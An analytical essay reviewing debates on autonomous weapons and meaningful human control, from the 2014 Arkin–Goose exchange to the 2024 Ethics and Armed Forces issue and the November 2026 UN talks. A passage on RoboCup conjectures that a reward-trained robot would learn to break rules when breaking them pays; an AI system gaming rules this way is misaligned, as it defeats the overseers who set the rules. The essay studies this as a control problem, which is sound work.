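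Goose conceded that nobody can prove these problems insoluble. Since nobody can prove them soluble either, he invoked the precautionary principle. Under this principle, anyone who wants to do something that might cause harm must prove that it will not, and states can take preventive measures without waiting for scientific certainty. The burden of proof therefore falls on the developers of autonomous weapons rather than their critics.

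But a ban also has uncertain consequences. If Arkin's hopes are justified, more civilians would die under a ban, and he could demand that Goose prove the opposite. (Maciek Zając returned to the burden of proof in the journal's 2024 issue.) Since each can demand proof from the other, Goose needs a reason why a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken deployment. His remarks on the arms race provide one, because states can lift a ban but can hardly recall weapons that others have copied.

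Koch later defended a narrower version of the principle with Niklas Schörnig in *Autonome Drohnen* (2017). They reserved it for very large risks in which everyone has to bear the damage, including people who would never have shared in the benefits. They were thinking of two autonomous weapons that meet and set off a cascade of attacks, though they said only that autonomous weapons "possibly" belong in this category. Their version is easier to defend than Goose's, but it gives no reason to forbid a weapon whose failures would stay small and local.

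Goose cited the 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons as a precedent for a preventive ban. The United States and China had prototypes, but no army had fielded them. The United States and others resisted at first, but states came to accept the Red Cross committee's finding that the lasers would cause unnecessary suffering, and they realised that their own forces would be better off if nobody had them.

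The ban on blinding lasers shows that states can ban a weapon before its first use, but the comparison with autonomous weapons is weaker in other respects. The objection to the laser was the injury it causes, whereas a missile causes the same wounds whether a person or a program selects the target. A blinding laser is also a single kind of device, while engineers can build autonomy into aircraft, ships and mines. Arkin cited a less encouraging precedent, the crossbow, which Pope Innocent II banned in 1139.

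### What Arkin and Goose disagreed about

Arkin and Goose both accepted a moratorium and referred to Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, who had asked governments for national moratoria in 2013. Arkin supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He also wrote that he would not oppose removing the weapons from the battlefield if international society saw fit. Goose recommended moratoria to countries that were not yet ready for a ban.

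Arkin and Goose disagreed about whether the pause should be permanent. Arkin thought that good enough test results could end it, and that existing law would then probably suffice. Goose wanted a treaty to make it permanent. If leaving killing to a machine is wrong in itself, no test result can change that. But Goose spent much of his essay predicting what robots will be unable to do, and tests could in principle refute those predictions.

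Arkin and Goose also had different weapons in mind, although they defined autonomous weapons in almost the same way. Arkin counted the Patriot missile system, the Phalanx guns on warships, anti-tank mines and loitering munitions as autonomous weapons already in use. "The horse is out of the barn", he wrote, and he thought a ban would be unenforceable. Goose wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. He treated comparable systems, such as the German Mantis, which shoots down incoming rockets, as precursors. He did not want to ban them, but he wanted governments to examine how much control people keep over them. Much of the disagreement over whether a ban is realistic comes from this difference.

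Goose and Arkin also disagreed on the more practical question of whether to restrict research. Goose wanted to ban only work explicitly meant for fully autonomous weapons or useful for nothing else, and to leave other military robotics research alone. The ban would presumably have covered Arkin's laboratory. Arkin argued against stifling such research before anyone knew whether it could protect civilians.

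By 2015 the two positions had moved closer. Arkin still called a ban premature and wanted regulation, but he now asked designers to build in human overrides "to ensure meaningful human control". An override only lets a person stop an attack, whereas Goose had demanded control over the decision to kill in every individual attack. Human Rights Watch still campaigns for a treaty. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow presents much of the later literature as two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. He then defends the intuition that there is something ethically wrong with targeting by autonomous weapons, which is Goose's moral objection without the predictions.

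### The German contributors

None of the German authors in the issue sided with Arkin. Karl Müllner wanted armed drones to protect patrols like the one he had seen ambushed, but he opposed software that selects targets. He gave his reasons in the German edition, zebis' *Anonymes Töten durch neue Technologien?* (2014). In air combat a pilot has to react at once, but signals between a drone and its pilot on the ground take time, especially via satellite. Some countries were therefore working on software that would make the decision on board from about 2025. Müllner found this "extremely problematic" because it moves the legal and moral judgement from the soldier in battle to the development departments of software companies. He wanted arms control and an international code of conduct to prevent it, "even if it were technically feasible".

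Müllner expected soldiers to make every decision to fire from the remotely controlled aircraft of the next 10 to 15 years. So far this has held for the Heron TP. But Koch, in *Of Men and Machines*, doubted that anyone who argues from technical progress can stop at leaving these decisions to soldiers. He wrote that sooner or later automatic fire will, in some situations, protect lives better than an operator's delayed or angry reaction. Müllner is open to this objection because his case for armed drones rested on protecting soldiers without delay.

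Jörg Wellbrink, a lieutenant colonel who worked on future research for the Bundeswehr, considered whether such weapons would be militarily useful. In *My new Fellow Soldier* (2014), he reported on a study by the Bundeswehr planning office that found no role for combat robots in the following five to ten years. Soldiers have to patrol past playing children and judge whether an approaching car is dangerous, but artificial intelligence could not improvise or cope with surprises. Weaker enemies would avoid open battle and lay ambushes. Someone would also have to supply the robots with power and ammunition, protect them from hackers and recover the damaged ones.

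These judgements concerned the technology of 2014 and robots that would replace a soldier in a squad. Autonomy has since reached the Bundeswehr in another form, in loitering munitions that can finish an attack after the radio link fails. Wellbrink was more far-sighted about opponents, warning that enemies with fewer scruples might use robots that react faster and shoot more accurately. He wanted the Bundeswehr to prepare for them. He also noted that the law would not justify a robot in killing someone merely for threatening it. This is an awkward consequence of Arkin's first advantage, because a machine with no life to defend cannot claim self-defence. Koch and Schörnig reported that under the newer, individualist theory of just war, such a robot would first have to try to capture its target.

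Stefan Oeter made the most far-reaching legal objection. He saw autonomous weapons as the extreme form of the American "signature strikes", in which the decision to fire already follows a fixed routine. He argued that humanitarian law presupposes a military decision-maker who conscientiously weighs the expected harm to civilians and takes personal responsibility for the result. With an autonomous weapon, in his view, mistakes are hidden in program code, and only the apparatus as a whole, which has no conscience, can be blamed for them.

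If Oeter is right, even a robot that always reached the correct result would not comply with the law. Arkin could reply that the commander who sends it out has done the weighing beforehand. That seems plausible for an hour's mission over an empty stretch of sea. It seems less plausible the longer the weapon operates and the more the situation can change, because the commander can weigh less in advance.

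Koch thought that much of the debate was about the wrong question. Strictly speaking, a weapon never "decides", so people cannot hand the decision over to it, and talking as if they could diverts attention from the blurring of human responsibility. Koch asked whether we should use machines that make it so unclear who decided what that we end up believing the machine did. The danger begins before full autonomy, because operators who can no longer assess a computer's output when under pressure are in effect taking orders from it, even if they press the button themselves.

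In 2017 Koch and Schörnig added that responsibility is a social relation, which law and other institutions often have to create. A society might therefore agree whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the user is responsible for the damage an autonomous weapon does. This could close the accountability gap that worried Goose. It would not resolve Oeter's objection, because he wanted someone to weigh the harm before the attack, and liability applies only after it.

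## The 2024 issue on artificial intelligence, human control and dignity

For its tenth anniversary, the journal returned to the subject of its first issue because, as Rüdiger Frank wrote in his editorial to *AI and Autonomy in Weapons* (Ethics and Armed Forces, 2024), much had happened since, although not every argument about autonomous weapons was new. Ukraine was reportedly producing and using partly autonomous drones. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that identifies people as possible targets, had added to fears that soldiers follow such recommendations without much thought. The Bundeswehr was also working on artificial intelligence, and the UN General Assembly had passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Frank concluded that the debate is also about how people and algorithms work together, including in cases where a person still gives the order to fire.

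Not every contribution deals with weapons. Henning Lahmann wrote about disinformation, and for the Special the editors asked ChatGPT about the future of war. Bernhard Koch contributed two essays. In *Is There a Right to Use Military Force Below the Threshold of War?* he recalled that German politicians had always insisted that the Bundeswehr would buy only drones and never "killer robots".

### Who has to prove what

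Catherine Connolly wrote for Stop Killer Robots, the campaign that Goose had represented in 2014. In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), she explained how an autonomous weapon works. Its designers give it a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a tank. The weapon compares its sensor data with this profile and attacks if they match. The person who launched it does not choose the particular target and may not know exactly when or where it will strike.

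Connolly wants a treaty with two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot keep under meaningful human control and any meant for attacking people. The second would allow the rest if users can understand and predict the weapon, and if they limit the duration, area and scale of its use. Goose had demanded human control over every individual attack, whereas Connolly's second tier would let a weapon find a tank by itself once someone has set these limits.

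She is stricter about people because a profile of a person has to rely on signs such as weight, body heat or movement. Whether someone is a lawful target depends on other things, such as whether they are fighting, wounded or captured.

In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, the Polish philosopher Maciek Zając (2024) challenges the idea of a universal ban. He describes the debate as deadlocked, with no major participant ever having changed sides. But armies will either field these weapons or not, so governments have to act before the philosophers agree. In such a case, he thinks it reasonable to settle who has to prove what. He divides the burden of proof, which Goose's precautionary principle had placed entirely on the developers.

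Zając argues that those who defend autonomous weapons must show, through realistic tests of each model, that it can comply with the law of war in the surroundings where an army means to use it. He suspects that many designs will fail, especially those based on machine learning, and he wants ethicists to stop industry and armies from lowering this standard. But he rejects the claim that no autonomous weapon could ever comply, because a single counterexample refutes it. His example is the "loyal wingman", an unmanned fighter that could attack enemy aircraft on its own in a zone closed to civilian traffic. The crew of a modern fighter cannot surrender in the air except by bailing out, so in his view everyone aboard a hostile aircraft in that zone is a legitimate target.

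For every other kind of objection, he places the burden on supporters of a ban. The law of war already balances humanity against military necessity, but these objections have not been weighed in that way. He argues that people can enjoy human rights only in a state that can defend itself, so a government that rejects a revolutionary weapon without a good reason fails its citizens. Asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to do without such a weapon means asking them to take a serious risk. Objections must therefore rest on values as widely shared as national defence, and people must be able to raise them against other weapons too.

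Zając finds that none of them passes. The danger to nuclear deterrence comes closest, but only some autonomous weapons would threaten nuclear forces. Terrorists and dictators already break the law and would ignore a new treaty. The demand for a fair fight fails because a defender does not owe an attacker a chance of winning.

The counterexample works, although Zając overstates it when he writes that there is "no conceivable reason" to expect violations. An airliner can stray into a closed zone, and the unmanned fighter would then have to recognise it as an airliner, which the crew of the USS Vincennes failed to do in 1988. But human pilots face the same problem, so this does not make the autonomous weapon unlawful in itself.

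The other half of the argument is weaker. Zając assumes that the weapons would bring a military advantage at least as large as that of drones, since otherwise the debate would hardly matter. This is a large assumption, and the burden on his opponents depends on it. His examples also describe a country that gives up a weapon its enemy may keep. A treaty would require both to give it up, and if both complied, neither would fall behind. Zając could reply that Russia would not comply, which is a serious concern for Ukraine, but then the dispute would be about verification and enforcement. His point about terrorists and dictators would count just as much against the ban on chemical weapons, which still makes those weapons harder to obtain even though some governments have broken it.

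Zając's argument also does little to weaken Connolly's proposal. Her second tier might well allow the unmanned fighter because it attacks aircraft, though she does not say whether attacking a crewed aircraft counts as targeting people. Zając ends by advising critics to make narrower and more specific objections. A ban on weapons that target people is narrower, but its supporters must explain why people should be treated differently from tanks.

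### Dignity

The usual reason is human dignity. In the table of contents, the editors of Ethics and Armed Forces summed up Bernhard Koch's view as "Digitized killing undermines considerations of human dignity from the outset". Koch's *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* (2024), a revised version of a 2022 conference talk, is much more cautious than that summary.

Koch accepts that a more precise autonomous weapon might spare people the slow, miserable deaths that imprecise weapons have often caused, so the manner of death does not decide the matter for him. He also has no general objection to autonomous machines that act on human bodies. Most of us would let a robot take out our appendix if robots had better results than surgeons. But an operation serves the patient, while killing is final and does not serve the person killed. Koch argues that the least we owe to someone we kill is to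 be aware that we are killing a human being, and a machine without consciousness cannot be aware of this. In a deliberately provocative footnote, he adds that for the machine, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. In his view, people commit the violation by using a technology that bypasses this awareness.

Koch thus names a specific duty towards enemy soldiers that a lawful autonomous weapon would breach, which partly answers Zając's complaint that nobody does so. But the commander knows that there are people in the trench and that the weapon will kill them, and an artillery crew often knows no more than that. Koch would have to explain why such general knowledge is enough for firing a shell but not for using an autonomous weapon.

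He concedes that the argument "probably stands on shaky ground" and rests on moral intuition, and he advises the campaign for a ban to stress the security risks. He also warns against saying that the weapons reduce a person to a data point, a phrase Connolly uses too. Other military systems also reduce people to data points, he argues, and the armies that use them will hardly agree that this is wrong. He still worries that we may lose our own dignity by leaving decisions about killing to algorithms.

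In *AI for the Armed Forces Does not Need a Special Morality!*, Erny Gillen (2024) argues that the military needs no separate moral rules. He starts from UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence, adopted with the support of 193 countries, which says that artificial intelligence should not harm or subordinate any human being. Gillen infers that nobody, whether loan applicant, patient, criminal or soldier, should be subject to a purely automated decision, least of all one about life and death. He therefore proposes a single principle for the UN negotiations, that autonomous weapons may directly target only enemy weapons systems. Under this principle, soldiers using those systems may die as indirect victims, within the limits of proportionality. He considers a general ban on autonomous weapons as utopian as a ban on war.

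The principle is clear and would allow Zając's unmanned fighter, but it does not follow from the UNESCO text as easily as Gillen suggests. If artificial intelligence may harm no one, it may not destroy a tank with its crew inside. The principle is also hard to apply to infantry, because a drone can hardly hit a rifle without hitting the soldier who carries it. Gillen thinks the delegations should agree because their countries have already accepted the UNESCO recommendation. But he notes in a footnote that the United States had not yet rejoined UNESCO when the recommendation was adopted.

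Koch and Gillen both have a background in Catholic theology, but neither bases his argument on it. Koch was then acting director of the Institute for Theology and Peace and taught moral theology in Freiburg. He mentions the belief that God created humans in his image mainly to point out that not everyone shares it. He does cite Pope Francis, who lamented a "technocratic paradigm" in which people treat moral problems as technical ones. Gillen has a doctorate in Catholic ethics and was vicar general of the Archdiocese of Luxembourg, yet he appeals to UNESCO, Kant and the German Ethics Council and quotes no church document. His principle is similar to the ban that the Holy See proposed in November 2026 but less strict, since he accepts that soldiers may die as indirect victims.

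### What counts as control

Connolly's treaty depends on what meaningful human control is. In *Humanity in War?*, Susanne Beck and Schirin Barlag (2024) approached the concept through two criminal law texts, the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, and Germany's code for war crimes and similar offences. If a partly automated weapon kills civilians unlawfully, courts would normally hold the last person involved responsible, because that person approved the attack or failed to stop it. Pressing the button is enough to make someone a cause of the deaths, and someone who presses it knowingly may also have acted with intent.

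Neither test takes proper account of whether the operator was in a position to decide. Operators usually have neither the time nor the means to check what the machine suggests. They tend to trust its results too much, which psychologists call automation bias. They also know that they will have to justify themselves if they reject a suggestion that turns out to have been correct. Beck and Barlag therefore want criminal responsibility to depend also on whether the operator had effective control.

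They explain what this involves using five criteria from Jonathan Kwik: awareness, weaponeering, context control, predictability and accountability. An invented case shows what the criteria require. A loitering munition circles over a front line, searching for rocket launchers. It reports one at the edge of a village, and the operator has twenty seconds to approve the attack.

Awareness means the operator knows how the software recognises a launcher, what it tends to mistake for one (perhaps a fire engine with a ladder) and who may be in the houses nearby. The operator cannot learn any of this from a picture of the vehicle with a percentage next to it. Weaponeering means choosing a warhead and angle of attack that will destroy the launcher and spare the houses. Context control requires that somebody has limited the search to a certain area and period, and that the operator can break off the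 attack. The operator loses that ability if jamming cuts the radio link and the munition finishes its approach alone, as some of the Bundeswehr's new ones can.

To be predictable, the munition must do what the operator expects. For example, it must not pick another vehicle when the launcher disappears into a barn. The operator must also be able to understand why it suggested this target. Accountability requires that investigators can find out afterwards who set the search area, who allowed only twenty seconds and who approved the strike.

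If the vehicle was a fire engine, a court that looks only at causation and intent could end its inquiry with the operator. Under Beck and Barlag's condition, it would have to ask what anyone could have checked in twenty seconds, and it might then have to examine the officer who set the time limit. But they give no minimum time or maximum error rate, and they say specific, practicable requirements still have to be worked out. These would be stricter for a loitering munition than for a reconnaissance drone.

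Others in the issue doubted that this kind of control is possible. In *“Meaningful Human Control” and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, Hälterlein and Weber questioned whether such control can preserve human autonomy when people work with learning machines.

### Football robots, rifles and trenches

In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Systems*, Daniel Giffhorn and Reinhard Gerndt (2024) study rule-breaking in a harmless setting, the RoboCup, where humanoid robots play football without outside control. They distinguish a robot's "mission functionality", the software for scoring and defending, from its "rule functionality", which restricts it to permitted moves. When two robots fight for the ball, they have to separate within 15 seconds. Each robot keeps its own time, so the one whose clock reaches 15 seconds first withdraws and may leave its opponent a chance to score. The teams noticed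 this and slightly adjusted their robots' clocks, because they preferred to risk a penalty than to probably concede a goal.

Here people bent the rule, but Giffhorn and Gerndt add that a robot that learns from rewards and penalties might have made the same adjustment itself. They ask whether the programmer, the operator or the robot would then be to blame. Their conjecture is plausible, because such a robot will learn to break a rule whenever doing so brings it more reward, after penalties, than obeying. A football referee punishes fouls at once, but in war punishment may come years later or never, so a learning weapon would obey only if its designers had penalized violations heavily enough during training.

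Zając wanted realistic tests of each model. Nathan Wood thinks general results from such tests can mislead. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, which the editors added to the issue later, he gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a sandy desert than in a forest. A trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand will still get better results with it than a beginner. A single score for the rifle would not show these differences, so Wood would ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task when particular people use it in a particular place.

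Wood's other example is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If soldiers fire it where there are both, it may hit the civilian one without malfunctioning, and Wood blames the soldiers. This supports limits like Connolly's, because users know less about the place a weapon will strike when it searches for longer or over a larger area.

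Wood also argues that an autonomous system could clear an enemy trench without direct human oversight if its users confined it to the trench and to a short period. Wood compares this to artillery, since a crew shelling the same trench does not make a new judgement before each shell. The comparison overlooks soldiers who try to surrender. A distant gunner cannot see them, but a drone in the trench would have them on camera, and the law protects anyone whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise, as surrendering.

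### "Superior technologies"

For the Special, Frank interviewed Ansgar Rieks, a former deputy chief of the German air force, and the computer scientist Wolfgang Koch (not Bernhard Koch) about the Future Combat Air System, a European project for a manned fighter accompanied by drones. In the interview, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, Wolfgang Koch said that whoever does without superior technology gives up the ability to act "in an ethically responsible way". Rieks agreed, saying that a better picture of the situation and more accurate weapons make it easier to meet ethical criteria. He also said that an army that banned artificial intelligence while its opponents used it would lose every conflict.

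Taken literally, the claim is false, because an army with inferior weapons can still refuse to attack civilians. It is more convincing if it is about accuracy, since a commander with accurate weapons can carry out some missions that would otherwise kill too many bystanders. But only one side can have superiority, and it helps an aggressor as much as a defender. Wolfgang Koch also admitted that he had long expected algorithms to clear the fog of war and allow surgical precision, and that the war in Ukraine had surprised him.

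Both men insisted that people must stay responsible. Wolfgang Koch described a frigate that defends itself fully automatically against low-flying missiles. The commander is responsible for switching the system on, and would not switch it on in Kiel during the sailing festival. Rieks wanted pilots always to be able to override the machine. He mentioned the pilot's decision to land an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, which the machine would almost certainly have rejected. He also mentioned the mid-air collision at Überlingen in 2002, which the automatic warning systems would have prevented if the air traffic controller had not intervened. An operator therefore has to know at the time whether intervening would prevent an accident or cause one.

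Rieks warned that operators who follow a bad recommendation will be told they should have relied on their experience, while those who reject a good one will be told they ignored an excellent system. He suggested that the software should show how certain each recommendation is, and that armies should treat its errors as openly as aviation treats human errors.

Two years later, Beck described the same trap from a legal perspective and called the operator a "scapegoat in the loop". In her essay in *Militär* (2026), an issue of the magazine *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, she no longer asks whether armies may use artificial intelligence, because they already do. In her view, operators must understand the situation and the basis of the machine's suggestions, the task must not overtax them, and they must have enough time to intervene and be able to do so. Where a machine is too fast for this,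 Beck considers whether people could exercise control earlier, through training, a part in approving the system or exact knowledge of its error rate. If that is not enough either, she wants the system called fully autonomous, even with a person at the screen, and she considers it problematic to blame that person.

Beck also discusses "impossibility structures", technical barriers that keep a weapon from committing certain violations and might even block an unlawful human order. The weapon would then override the human, the reverse of Rieks's override. Such a barrier seems feasible for a fixed rule, like never firing at the coordinates of a hospital, but is much harder to imagine for proportionality. Beck and Barlag had themselves written in 2024 that program code can never be complete.

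### From Vienna to Geneva

Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva, took part in the UN talks. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Bilgeri (2024) blamed their slow progress mainly on the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which lets a few states block the others. Austria therefore also took the matter to the General Assembly, where 164 states supported its resolution and five opposed it in a 2023 committee vote. In April 2024 the Austrian government hosted 144 states in Vienna, where its foreign minister spoke of an "Oppenheimer moment". Bilgeri took this to mean there was still some chance to regulate the weapons before they spread. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a treaty by 2026.

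Connolly lists Germany among the resolution's co-sponsors, though Bilgeri does not discuss Germany's position. Co-sponsoring it did not commit Germany to a treaty, since the resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The coalition parties had gone further in their 2021 agreement, which allowed armed drones, and promised to work to outlaw lethal autonomous weapons that are completely beyond human control. Because of the word "completely", this promise would not cover a weapon with a scapegoat in the loop, although Beck would call such a weapon fully autonomous.

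The same question divided the experts in Geneva. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) reported that after their September 2025 meeting they still disagreed about how to define the weapons and how to ensure human control. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) found that governments' positions were more nuanced than the public debate over whether to have a treaty suggested. Connolly wrote in 2024 that there were no verified reports of a weapon choosing and attacking a target without human approval. According to Beck, a representative of the Ukrainian defence industry reported in June 2026 that a fully autonomous system had been used successfully against Russian soldiers, but Beck does not yet regard such weapons as clearly proven.

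On 21 November 2026, after a week of negotiations, the convention's members agreed to start developing rules. They have two years, and the rules may be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding law, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) adds that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Bilgeri had warned in 2024 that non-binding rules would not keep states from pushing the boundaries further. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".
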